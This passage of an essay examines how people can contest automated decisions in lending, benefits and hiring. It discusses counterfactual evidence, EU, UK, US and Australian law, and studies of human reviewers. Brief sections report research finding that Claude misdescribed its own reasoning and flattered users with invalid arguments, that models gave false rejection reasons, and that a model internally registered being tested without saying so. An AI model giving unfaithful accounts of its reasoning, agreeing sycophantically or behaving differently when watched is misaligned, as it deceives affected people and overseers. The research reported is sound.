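Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that a bank should accept by its own principles. One is predictive multiplicity. Training a model involves choices that the data do not settle, such as the random numbers used to start it, so the same procedure can produce many models that are about equally accurate. Researchers call these models a *Rashomon set*, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event.

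Suppose a bank trains 100 such models, and 65 refuse a woman while 35 approve her. If approval is the epistemically correct answer, 65% of the models are wrong about her, and if refusal is, 35% are. So a model picked at random has at least a 35% chance of deciding her case wrongly. In general, provided the bank's record of her is accurate, P(d̂ ≠ d) ≥ min{P(d̂ = 1), P(d̂ = 0)}.

That 35% describes the bank's way of making models, not the probability that her refusal was wrong. If refusal is the correct answer, her refusal is correct however many other models give a different answer. Nearly two-thirds of them also refuse her, so the split is a better reason to review her case than to approve the loan.

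The reason the models disagree determines what the bank should look for. If their estimates all fall between 78% and 82%, she is a borderline case, and more modelling will not settle the decision. If they range from 40% to 95%, the bank knows little about people like her, and further information could help a great deal. Freiesleben and colleagues want banks to tell applicants how far the models disagreed. To do so, a bank would have to train and check many models, and select them without regard to the applicant so that it could not pick a set that happened to agree.

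A decision based on wrong data is simpler to challenge. Suppose the bank's file on an applicant includes a debt that belongs to someone else with the same name. The model estimates her chance of repayment at 74% with the debt included and 83% without it. The threshold is 80%, so by its own rule the bank should have approved the loan. If the corrected estimate were only 78%, the file would still need correcting, but the refusal would stand. This argument assumes that the model produces correct decisions when its data are right, which a bank that relies on the model can hardly deny. To make the argument, the applicant has to see her file and run the model on corrected data, much as Stewart's proposed test copy would allow.

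Freiesleben and colleagues call the remaining kind *overruling evidence*, a relevant fact that the model never considered. Suppose 100 applicants have the same recorded details, X, and 70 of them would repay. The bank requires an 80% chance of repayment, so it refuses them all. But 20 of them have a guarantor, and 18 of those 20 would repay, compared with 52 of the other 80. If an applicant shows that she has a guarantor, her estimated chance of repaying rises from 70% to 90%, and the bank should now approve her. A new fact, E, is overruling evidence if the correct decision based on X and E together differs from the one based on X alone.

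Freiesleben and colleagues support this with a proof that considering more facts never increases the expected number of normatively wrong decisions. The proof as stated works only for a threshold of 50%. Suppose a bank requires an 80% chance of repayment, and 81 of its 100 applicants would repay. It approves them all and makes 19 mistakes. A new fact then splits the applicants into two groups of 50, with 39 people who would repay in the first (78%) and 42 in the second (84%). The bank now refuses the first group and makes 47 mistakes, 39 wrongful refusals and 8 bad loans.

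The principle holds if the bank weighs each error by the harm it does. An 80% threshold makes sense for a bank that regards a bad loan as four times as harmful as a wrongful refusal. On that scale, the extra evidence reduces total harm from 76 to 71. More evidence therefore serves the bank's aims, but sometimes by leading it to refuse more people who would have repaid.

Overruling evidence is also the hardest kind to use. The bank usually has no model that includes guarantors, so the applicant must persuade someone that her guarantor matters, and how much. Some refusals are wrong even though no evidence available at the time could show it, as when an applicant with hopeless finances is about to win the lottery.

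### A lower bar for a challenge

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, are also pessimistic about counterfactuals, but they set a lower standard for evidence. In their view, information makes a decision contestable if it shows a serious possibility of error, enough to start a review. Freiesleben and colleagues ask what should overturn the decision. The applicant who was 38 marks short of approval has no case for reversal under that stricter test, but might well have grounds for a review under Huang and Grote's.

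Most models make errors somewhere, so many people who were rightly refused could also meet the lower bar by finding an odd counterfactual. This makes appeals less useful for finding mistakes, because that depends on people who were wrongly refused being much more likely to appeal than those who were rightly refused.

The two papers differ most over discrimination. Huang and Grote imagine an applicant, Kenji, who would have been hired if he had one more year of experience, or if he were white. The extra year may be the smallest change, but the dependence on race is enough for him to demand that the employer revoke the decision. This counterfactual concerns only his own case. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave out such complaints because they consider only whether a prediction is accurate. A model trained on data from an unfair society could be accurate by their definition and still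 discriminate.

However, Kenji has to receive the right counterfactual, and an employer would rather send him the one about experience. Huang and Grote call this selection "explanation hacking", a term from Emily Sullivan and Atoosa Kasirzadeh. A full check takes many tests, because a model might still reject a woman of colour if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept her if both were. With three forbidden characteristics there are seven combinations to test, and with ten there are 1,023. A model that isn't given race can also discriminate through a stand-in such as a postcode, and changing the recorded race would not reveal this.

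Huang and Grote treat the two sides as adversaries. Freiesleben and colleagues mostly assume that a bank and a good borrower both want the right answer, but acknowledge that many real disputes are different. Robodebt, which the Australian government expected to save money, fits Huang and Grote's assumption better.

Explanations are more useful for pointing people towards evidence. Huang and Grote describe Yaojun, a vegan whom a hospital's model classes as being at high risk of chronic fatigue. The counterfactual explanation he gets is that he would be at lower risk if he ate meat. The usual link between a vegan diet and fatigue is a lack of iron, but Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron. He can see from the counterfactual which assumption to challenge, and his diagnosis is the evidence that overrules it, but he needs to know a good deal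 of medicine to connect the two.

For finding mistakes in the record, both papers favour showing people their file over explaining the decision. In Huang and Grote's example, a bank has the wrong ratio of debt to income for a customer, Aisha. A counterfactual would reveal the mistake only if it mentioned that ratio, whereas the file would always show it. Both papers would also let people put questions to the model. Huang and Grote would limit the number of questions, because enough answers can let someone copy the model or infer private data from it, and would provide caseworkers to help people choose what to ask.

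### Reasons that language models write

An official who uses a language model can ask it for reasons. Researchers call an explanation *plausible* if it sounds reasonable to people and *faithful* if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output, a distinction that *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) adopts. Language models are very good at producing plausible explanations, but American lenders must give the reasons they actually used, so plausibility is not enough for them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that opacity is a legal obstacle to using AI in mortgage assessments.

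According to Inc. Russia, researchers at Anthropic found in 2025 that the company's model Claude did arithmetic by running two calculations side by side, one for the approximate answer and one for the exact figure, but described a different method when asked. They also found that Claude can construct convincing but invalid arguments to agree with a user. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adds that asking for an explanation may change the decision, and that asking the same question again can produce a different answer with different reasons.

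Researchers can test a stated reason without seeing inside the model. In a test described in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), a model judges a sentence about Jordan, who stays late to finish a colleague's report, and explains its judgement. The researchers then add the word "secretly" to the sentence. If the judgement changes, a faithful explanation should mention that word. An auditor could run the same test by changing the postcode in a loan application.

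Rastogi (2026) ran the experiment closest to a refusal letter, in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* Small open models answered quiz questions by choosing among candidates, such as films, each with a short profile. They then gave a missing fact, such as the date of a director's death, as the reason for rejecting a candidate. Rastogi added a sentence supplying that fact and asked the question again. When three models chose among four candidates, this changed the choice more often than adding an irrelevant sentence did (odds ratio 3.57). The effect did not hold up statistically with three other models, or when the original three chose among six candidates. The stated reason therefore mattered in some cases, but not reliably.

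About 32% of the specific complaints in Rastogi's study were plainly false, because the profile already contained the fact that the model listed as missing. This failure is alarming, but it is also the easiest for an affected person to use in a challenge. If a letter lists a payslip as missing from her application and the file contains one, she can prove the letter wrong without knowing what really produced the refusal.

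Other results are more favourable. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that reading a model's explanations improved the accuracy of predictions about its behaviour in other cases by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. For the best models, the explanations corrected about a third of the predictions that had been wrong. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models edited a text to try to reverse their own decision, and their success rate rose 12 points with each doubling in model size. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found no such steady gain beyond a modest level of ability. The tests may account for part of the disagreement, since *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that tests of faithfulness rest on different assumptions and can reach different conclusions.

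These results make it unreasonable to dismiss a model's stated reasons as uninformative. But they are averages, and an applicant needs to know about her own refusal. A reason can still help her if the deciding body adopts it as its justification, because she can then rebut it whether or not it faithfully describes how the model reached its output. This gives her little protection if an official can ask the model for a new reason each time she disproves one, so the deciding body would have to stand by the reasons it first gave.

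### Reading the model's internal activity

Engineers can also study the model's activations, the numbers it computes while it works, instead of relying on its own account. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from that description alone. The closer the rebuilt activation is to the original, the higher the description scores. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which the model's activations represented that it was being tested, although this did not appear in its written output.

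A description can be false even when the reconstruction is good, because the training does not directly reward truth. The descriptions can be wrong or made up, according to Neuronpedia (2026), a site where people can try the method on open models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings by other means.

In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Jack Lindsey described a change of direction at Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of models. For years the team had aimed at a full account of a model's mechanisms, but this has proved difficult, and it now favours work that can improve safety within about 18 months. Translating a model's internal activity into text has proved useful, and Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on it, but the team does not consider it reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The need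 for such translation is growing because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

Some researchers are more hopeful about a full account. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally, argued that people can now understand most of the individual units in large language models. He estimated from preliminary checks that about 90% of the units in one model have a single main function. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews the reactions in *I Can See Everything*, thinks the work is important but some of the excitement is overdone. People could also know what each unit does and still be far from knowing why millions of them together produced a particular refusal.

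An applicant cannot run any of these tools on her bank's model, and the companies that can are mainly looking for dangerous behaviour.

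## What does the law now require?

An applicant who cannot test her bank's model depends on what the law requires the bank to tell her and whether it requires the bank to reconsider her case. Countries differ on both points, as well as on which decisions their rules cover and who enforces them. Several changed their rules in 2026.

### Article 22 in the European Union

A French law of 1978 barred courts from relying solely on automated processing for decisions that assess people's behaviour. An EU directive extended the idea to other decisions in 1995, and it has been in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) since May 2018. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) sets out three conditions for the article to apply: there must be a decision, based solely on automated processing, that has legal effects on someone or affects them about as seriously. Refusing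 someone a social benefit has a legal effect. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a similarly serious effect.

Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. In 2017 Europe's data protection authorities said that a token review by a person does not take a decision outside the article. They also read it as a ban that applies whether or not anyone objects, although it is worded as a right. The ban does not apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Stricter conditions apply if the decision uses sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity.

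Under Article 22 of the GDPR, a company that relies on a contract or consent to justify an automated decision must let the person obtain human intervention, give her side and contest the decision. When a statute authorises the decision, as often happens with taxes and benefits, that statute must contain suitable safeguards, but Article 22 does not list them. A benefit claimant's rights can therefore depend more on national law than on the GDPR.

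The right to contest is also limited to solely automated decisions, as Freiesleben and colleagues point out. If a bank clerk weighs a woman's score along with the rest of her file and refuses her, Article 22 gives her no right to contest the clerk's decision, even if the score was wrong. She can still use the GDPR's separate right to have false data corrected.

### Two rulings on credit scores

In December 2023 the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the business receiving it "draws strongly" on it, for example to refuse a loan. Credit bureaus can therefore fall under Article 22 as well as lenders. If only the lender's refusal to lend to OQ had counted as a decision, nobody would have had to explain her score, because the lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. A lender can still argue that the score was only one factor among many,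 and an applicant has no easy way to find out how many people with low scores it accepts.

The second ruling, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, came in February 2025 and concerned what people can learn about automated decisions. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated check found CK's credit too weak. The GDPR entitles people in CK's position to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court held that they must be told the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, in a form they can understand. A complex formula is not enough. The Court suggested that a company might instead explain how far different personal data would have changed the result.

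That suggestion amounts to a counterfactual explanation, which is more useful to most people than a formula. But the German Credit experiment showed that a counterfactual often doesn't show whether a refusal was wrongful, so a company could satisfy the Court and still leave the customer without grounds for a challenge.

The ruling also requires a company that considers the information a trade secret to submit it to the regulator or a court, which then weighs the two sides' interests. The company can no longer simply refuse to disclose it, as SCHUFA did with OQ. Rijo reports that an Austrian court applied the ruling in May 2025 and gave a credit agency four weeks to provide a proper explanation.

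### The fine on Uber

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automated decisions about its drivers. Only one GDPR fine has been larger, the €1.2 billion that Ireland imposed on Meta in 2023. The case began when 171 French drivers went to a human rights group, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, which complained to the French regulator, CNIL, in 2020. The Dutch authority took over because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

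Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software monitored drivers' behaviour and their ratings from passengers. According to Reuters, it suspended some drivers on suspicion of making unnecessary detours to inflate fares or accepting trips they did not intend to complete. Low ratings could lead to suspension or permanent removal. The Dutch regulator found no human involvement in these decisions, as CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) confirms. It also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about how it made these decisions, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*. The regulator says Uber has since stopped the practice.

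Uber has appealed the decision. It says that it never automated permanent removals, that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that its policies provide for human review and let drivers dispute a suspension. It also calls the fine disproportionate, arguing that it removed only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure excludes drivers the software suspended for suspected fraud, and the authority has not published its own total.

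The two sides disagree partly about facts and partly about timing. Uber says drivers could dispute a suspension, but by then they had already lost income. Monique Verdier, the authority's deputy chair, said a person should have reviewed these decisions first. If the appeal court accepts that view, a good process for disputing decisions will not excuse a company that had no right to automate them.

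The fine reflects Uber's size more than the number of drivers. Regulators can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide turnover, and this fine is about 1.85% of Uber's €44.5 billion turnover for 2025. It may be reduced or annulled. According to a May 2026 analysis cited by PPC Land, courts had annulled, or companies were challenging, close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced so far. The fine also does not compensate the drivers for lost earnings, and PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped them obtain their data, is preparing a class action to seek that compensation, more than six years after the complaint.

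Many people do not know that they can complain. In a survey the Dutch authority published in April 2026, nearly two in five residents did not know they had a right to human intervention.

### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, proposed changing Article 22 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The new text would replace a right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of conditions under which companies may make them. It would also settle a dispute over the exception for decisions that are "necessary" for a contract. Automating a decision is arguably unnecessary if a person could make it, in which case the exception would rarely apply. The new text would let companies automate these decisions even if a person could make them. PPC Land observes that the case against Uber would have been different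 under such a rule.

National governments, which negotiate EU laws in the Council, seem reluctant to accept the proposed change to Article 22. An early draft of their compromise left it out, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, had opposed the change. In May 2026 the Council's presidency circulated another version, *Presidency revised compromise text on the Digital Omnibus* (Council of the EU, 2026). The proposal is still pending, so Article 22 applies as it stands but could still change.

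### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems, whether or not they make decisions without a human. Its heaviest duties concern "high-risk" systems, many of which Annex III lists by use. These uses include recruitment, education, policing, migration, the courts and access to essential services such as credit and public benefits.

Article 14 requires the companies that build high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign this work to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties concern the system as a whole, so an applicant cannot use Article 14 to demand that the overseer reconsider the decision to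 refuse her.

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people the right to an explanation of certain decisions that organisations make on the basis of a listed system's output. The decision must have legal or similarly serious effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. If the person asks, the organisation must clearly explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Systems that manage critical infrastructure are exempt (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*).

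The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the EU AI Act covers decisions in which a person took a real part, which Article 22 of the GDPR does not. But Article 86 does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right, and it does not entitle anyone to a human reviewer or a new decision. AlgoSoc argues in an essay that the article may have limited practical effect because it is overshadowed by the GDPR and applies only to high-risk systems.

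### Is Article 86 in force?

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the technical standards and many of the national authorities meant to enforce the Act were behind schedule. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, therefore postponed the rules for Annex III systems, including Article 14, to 2 December 2027.

The regulation does not postpone Article 86, which contains the right to an explanation. It postpones Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, while Article 86 is in Chapter IX, to which the general date of 2 August 2026 still applies. Read literally, this means the right has been in force since then. The Austrian Social Ministry (2025) gave the same date in a consumer manual written before the postponement.

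There is good reason to doubt that anyone can use it yet. The rule that makes an Annex III system "high-risk" is in the first section of Chapter III, so it applies only from December 2027. Until then, a bank can argue that its scoring system is not yet high-risk in law.

The other reason is a transitional rule in Article 111. Organisations that use a high-risk system placed on the market before December 2027, when the high-risk rules begin, come under the Act only if the system's design changes significantly after that date. Every system now making decisions about people predates the rules, so on a plain reading the Act's high-risk rules, including Article 86, do not yet bind the banks and agencies that use these systems.

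An applicant could reply that the legislature chose which provisions to delay and did not delay this one, and that Annex III already identifies the systems clearly enough. She could add that the transitional rule exists to spare companies from redesigning old products, and that a company can explain a decision without redesigning anything. These arguments are reasonable, but the text favours the bank. If the decision was solely automated, someone who wants an explanation today would do better to rely on the GDPR and the *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling.

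The transitional rule will still matter after December 2027. According to the regulation's preamble, once one unit of a model is on the market, the company can keep supplying units of that model under the old terms as long as the model is unchanged. A bank could therefore use an unchanged scoring system indefinitely. Systems meant for public authorities have a final deadline of 2 August 2030, so a benefit claimant may have to wait almost four more years.

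The delay also postpones Article 26's requirement that organisations tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them. That requirement, which would make Article 86 easier to use, will not apply until December 2027. Enforcement is also uneven. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reports that several member states had yet to appoint the authorities that will supervise some of these systems.

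### The United Kingdom

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU, then replaced it on 5 February 2026 with Articles 22A to 22D, under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The old article banned significant automated decisions, with exceptions. The new articles allow most such decisions if the deciding body provides safeguards. It must give the person information about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Decisions that use sensitive data are still banned, with exceptions.

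Suppose a letting agency uses software to reject would-be tenants. Before February it needed the applicant's explicit consent, a statute that authorised the practice, or an argument that automation was necessary for the tenancy contract. Now it can usually rely on its legitimate business interests. The ban no longer protects the rejected applicant, but she can still ask for a person to look at her case. She has to make that request herself, and many people do not, judging by how few patients appeal against American insurers' decisions.

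The safeguards apply when a decision has no "meaningful human involvement". The Act requires organisations to consider how far the decision relied on profiling, but does not otherwise define that phrase. Ministers can make regulations about what counts. It may be hard to tell whether involvement was meaningful in cases like the Child Benefit scheme, where staff opened each enquiry but had little information except the Home Office match. If staff acted on such matches today, HMRC could say that a person was involved, and a claimant could reply that the involvement was not meaningful. Either way, she could still use her ordinary right to ask HMRC to reconsider.

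### Due process in the United States

The United States has no general federal law on automated decisions. Someone harmed by a government agency can rely on the Constitution, which forbids the government to take away life, liberty or property without "due process of law". Courts count an existing welfare benefit as property for this purpose. The clause does not bind private lenders, insurers or employers.

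In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) the Supreme Court held that before New York stopped people's welfare payments, it had to give them notice with reasons, a chance to speak and to question hostile witnesses, the right to bring a lawyer if they could find one, and an impartial decision-maker who explained the result. The Court required the hearing to come first because people on welfare might have nothing to live on while they waited for one.

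*Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) replaced that fixed list with a balancing test in most later cases. Courts weigh what the person stands to lose, the risk of error and how far another safeguard would reduce it, and the cost to the government. This resembles a calculation, though courts do not attach numbers to it. For example, if an extra check costs $40 a case and prevents a wrongful loss of $3,000 in 2% of cases, it saves people an average of $60 a case and looks worth requiring. If it prevents that loss in only 1% of cases, it does not look worth requiring, because the average saving of $30 is less than the check costs.

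The risk of error is hard to establish, as the Court found. The parties put the reversal rate for disability decisions at either 58.6%, counting only those appealed after a first reconsideration, or 3.3%, counting all of them. The Court thought such figures rarely settle whether a procedure is fair. It was reassured that disability decisions were based mostly on medical reports, which it considered more reliable than the witness evidence in many welfare cases. A modern claimant might answer that automated systems also rely on documents, and that the software in Michigan drew wrong conclusions from them thousands of times.

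### Secret scores in Houston and Wisconsin

Two American courts reached different results on whether government can rely on a score whose workings a company keeps secret. In the Houston teachers' case of 2017, the federal judge let the teachers' claim go ahead but did not think the company had to reveal its code. The judge reasoned that if secret algorithms were incompatible with due process, the school district should be stopped from using them for such important decisions.

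A year earlier, in *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court had rejected a similar argument from Eric Loomis, who pleaded guilty to two lesser charges after police linked him to a drive-by shooting. The judge who sentenced him to six years in prison mentioned that a program called COMPAS rated him a high risk. The company behind the program would not disclose how it weighed his answers. The court found no violation because Loomis could check his answers for mistakes and the judge had other reasons for the sentence.

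Under the ruling, however, judges may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and the report they receive must warn them that the method is secret and that the score describes groups rather than individuals. Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem in the case.

The main legal difference is how much each score counted. Houston could dismiss a teacher largely because of her rating, whereas the Wisconsin court saw COMPAS as one consideration among several. That distinction is weaker than it looks, because a judge who does not know how a program reached a "high risk" rating cannot easily tell how much weight the rating deserves, or whether it counts the criminal record she has already considered. Neither ruling binds the rest of the country, since the Houston decision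 came from a trial court and the US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's appeal.

### California and Colorado

Some states are filling the gap for private companies. In 2025, California's privacy regulator completed rules for significant automated decisions about lending, housing, education, jobs and health care. Companies must comply from 1 January 2027. They must tell people beforehand that they use the technology, explain on request how it worked in their case, and let them opt out. A company often doesn't have to offer an opt-out if people can appeal to a human reviewer with the power to change the decision.

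California's rules apply only to technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making. A company falls outside them if a person knows how to interpret the output, considers it along with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. An earlier draft also covered technology that "substantially facilitates" a human decision, but the regulator dropped those words after businesses objected, which removed many screening and scoring tools from the rules. The state's privacy statute also exempts much of the data that banks and credit bureaus hold, so many people refused loans will have to rely on the federal duty to give reasons. Only the regulator and the state's attorney general can enforce the rules, so a rejected applicant cannot sue under them.

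Colorado passed a broader law in 2024. It covered AI that was a "substantial factor" in an important decision. Anyone turned down was to get the reasons, a chance to correct their data and an appeal, with human review where technically feasible. Lawmakers delayed the law and then rewrote it in 2026, before its main duties had begun. The new act, SB 26-189, also applies from 1 January 2027 and covers software that "materially influences" a decision.

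That wording includes decisions that people make with the help of software, which California's rules mostly do not cover. It also makes the quality of human involvement more important, and Colorado tries to define meaningful human review in its draft rules on the act. Businesses have objected to the draft. They have a financial interest in doing so, since a reviewer who must study each file costs far more than one who clicks to confirm. A vague standard is also a real problem for them, because a company needs to know how much checking will be enough before it refuses someone.

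Other countries have adopted or are considering similar rules. PPC Land reports that Kenya's data regulator adopted a requirement in 2026 that people be able to challenge a decision before someone with authority to reverse it. It also describes a bill in the US Congress, the SECURE Data Act, that would require companies to tell people when they use profiling to make decisions about their health care, housing or jobs, and to let them opt out. India's data protection law of 2023 goes less far, entitling people to a summary of the data an organisation holds on them but not to an explanation of a decision, according to the textbook *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

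### Australia and New Zealand

Laws passed in 2026 widen the use of automated decisions in Australia's disability insurance scheme and New Zealand's social security system. Laws like these usually exist to give the software legal authority, because a power parliament gives to an official does not automatically extend to a program.

In the Australian case *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a man received a computer-generated letter that seemed to cancel most of the interest on his tax debt if he paid a lump sum. He paid it, and the tax office then said he still owed the interest. Two of the three judges agreed with the tax office, holding that there had been no decision to cancel the interest because no official had gone through the mental process of reaching one. The dissenting judge thought the law should adapt to the way government now works.

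Australia's social security law treats a computer's decision as the decision of the department's head. This gives the department a valid decision and lets the claimant appeal against it like any other, but it does not make the decision correct. Robodebt's income averaging had no legal basis, and a clause that let a computer make decisions could not provide one.

The Robodebt Royal Commission wanted a single legal framework for automation across government. It recommended giving people a clear way to seek review, having departments explain in plain language how they use automation, and allowing independent experts to examine the rules and algorithms. Authorising automation one programme at a time makes it easy to grant the power first and leave these protections for later. As people in Arkansas discovered, a disabled person needs to be able to get an automated decision corrected before her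 support stops.

A more general Australian duty begins on 10 December 2026. Organisations covered by the Privacy Act will have to say in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions they rely on computer programs to make or help make, and what personal information the programs use. The duty does not entitle a person affected by a decision to an explanation of her own case or to a human reviewer.

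### How much turns on a few words

The table compares the main rules that apply to more than one kind of decision.

| | Decisions covered | What the person can learn | Human review | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, GDPR Article 22 | Solely automated, with serious effects | The logic and the likely consequences | Yes, if the decision relies on contract or consent; otherwise national law decides | Data protection authorities and courts |
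| EU, AI Act Article 86 | Based on a listed high-risk system, even if a person decides | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | No | National AI authorities, where they exist |
| UK, Articles 22A–22D | Significant, with no meaningful human involvement | Information about the decision | Yes, on request | The data protection regulator and courts |
| US Constitution | Government decisions that take away liberty or property | Usually notice and reasons | A hearing, before or after the loss | Courts |
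| California, from January 2027 | Significant, where software replaces or substantially replaces a person | Notice beforehand, and the logic on request | An opt-out or a human appeal, with exceptions | The privacy regulator and the attorney general |

Suppose an employer's software gives a job applicant 41 points out of 100. A manager opens her file, looks at the score for a minute and a half, and rejects her. In the EU and Britain, her right to contest the rejection depends on whether the manager's review counts as meaningful human involvement. If the score came from an outside company, an applicant in the EU can also argue, under the SCHUFA ruling, that the score itself was the automated decision. British courts do not have to follow that ruling.

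When a manager rejects a job applicant after seeing her automated score, California's new rules impose no duties on the employer if the manager understood the score, considered other information and could have hired her anyway. Colorado's law would probably cover her even if the manager had spent an hour on her file, as long as the score materially influenced the outcome. In the EU, Article 86 of the AI Act would entitle her to an explanation on similar grounds, once it has practical force. The US Constitution would not help her unless the employer was a public body, and even then an applicant usually has no property right in a job she does not yet hold.

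An employer can easily avoid a rule that covers only decisions based "solely" on automation, since adding a manager may remove the applicant's right to contest without changing the result. Regulators have tried to prevent this by discounting token reviews, but the applicant cannot see how long the manager looked at her file. A rule that covers tools that "materially influence" a decision is harder to avoid. But almost any tool that sorts or ranks applications has some influence, and a small employer may not know whether its own tool has enough for the rule to apply.

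Since 2023, European courts and regulators have mostly widened people's rights. They have brought credit bureaus under Article 22 of the GDPR, restricted trade secrecy and fined Uber. Lawmakers have moved in the opposite direction, with the EU delaying the AI Act's duties and Britain lifting most of its ban on solely automated decisions. Under American state laws, private companies will owe people duties in 2027 that few owe today, though California's are narrower than its regulator first proposed.

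## Does a human reviewer keep an automated decision under control?

Laws that depend on whether a manager took a real part in a decision assume that a person who looks at a program's output will catch its errors. Whether she does depends partly on how much time she has. A reviewer who gets through 240 files in an eight-hour day has two minutes for each. If the program is wrong in 5% of cases, 12 of those files contain a mistake. If she overrides it in 1% of cases, she changes two or three files a day, so she corrects at most a fifth of its errors even if every change is right. If half her changes are wrong, she adds as many errors as she removes. Half an hour for each file would give her time to check properly, but the agency would then need 15 reviewers to do the work one does now.

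ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, had refused more than 300,000 payment requests in two months after software flagged them, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account and said the process sped up payment for routine care. From 2014, Polish job centres used a program that sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could get. Clerks could change a person's group, but Panoptykon, a digital rights organisation, found that they did so in only 0.58% of cases. The program may often have been right, but Panoptykon also found that clerks had little time to think about the result and feared trouble with their supervisors if they changed it.

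### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021) that governments have adopted human review without evidence that it works. He examined 41 laws, guidance documents and manuals from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as the GDPR does. Another 14 emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and the other seven call for "meaningful" human involvement.

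Green thinks all these policies fail. Restrictions on solely automated decisions are easy to avoid, and they rarely matter in criminal courts and child protection, where a person usually makes the final decision. Officials who use their discretion tend to override the program in the wrong cases. The policies that call for meaningful involvement never define it, although they suggest that a reviewer should be free to disagree with the program, should understand how it works and should weigh all the other relevant information. Green argues that judges are already free to disagree with risk scores, with poor results, and that the other two conditions are very hard to meet.

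He also argues that these policies shift the blame for a bad program onto junior staff. The company that built COMPAS acknowledged that the tool could make mistakes and said staff should be encouraged to override it where appropriate. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses a risk score to help decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. The county expected few if any unintended harms because its workers were willing to use their own discretion. If the score is wrong about a family, the worker who failed to override it looks responsible, while the people who built and bought it do not. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

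Green would instead require an agency to justify an algorithm in writing before using it. The justification would have to include evidence that the planned human review works, and the public would have to approve it. Under such a rule, HMRC would have had to defend dropping the payroll check from its Child Benefit scheme.

### How people use a machine's advice

In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students fly a simulated aircraft and watch its gauges. Some students also had a computer that warned them of problems, and they knew that the gauges were perfectly reliable and the computer was not. When the computer failed to warn of a problem, the students who had it noticed the problem 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. Psychologists call missing a problem because the machine gave no warning an *omission error*. The students with the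 computer also made many *commission errors*, in which they followed its advice even though other evidence contradicted it.

Training and experience help reviewers catch a system's mistakes, but not enough. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists graded about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced graded 82% and 46% correctly.

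People can also trust a program too little. Green cites studies in which they discounted accurate advice and followed bad advice, so the problem is that they cannot tell the two apart. Algorithmic advice can still make their predictions more accurate overall. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were better at the task than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. A reviewer is therefore most useful on cases where she knows more than the program.

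Field evidence comes mainly from courts and the police. In several parts of the United States, judges have often overridden recommendations to release defendants before trial, which raised the number in jail. The judges may accept less risk than the tool's designers, so the overrides alone do not prove that they were wrong. Green also found that judges were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score, which is harder to defend.

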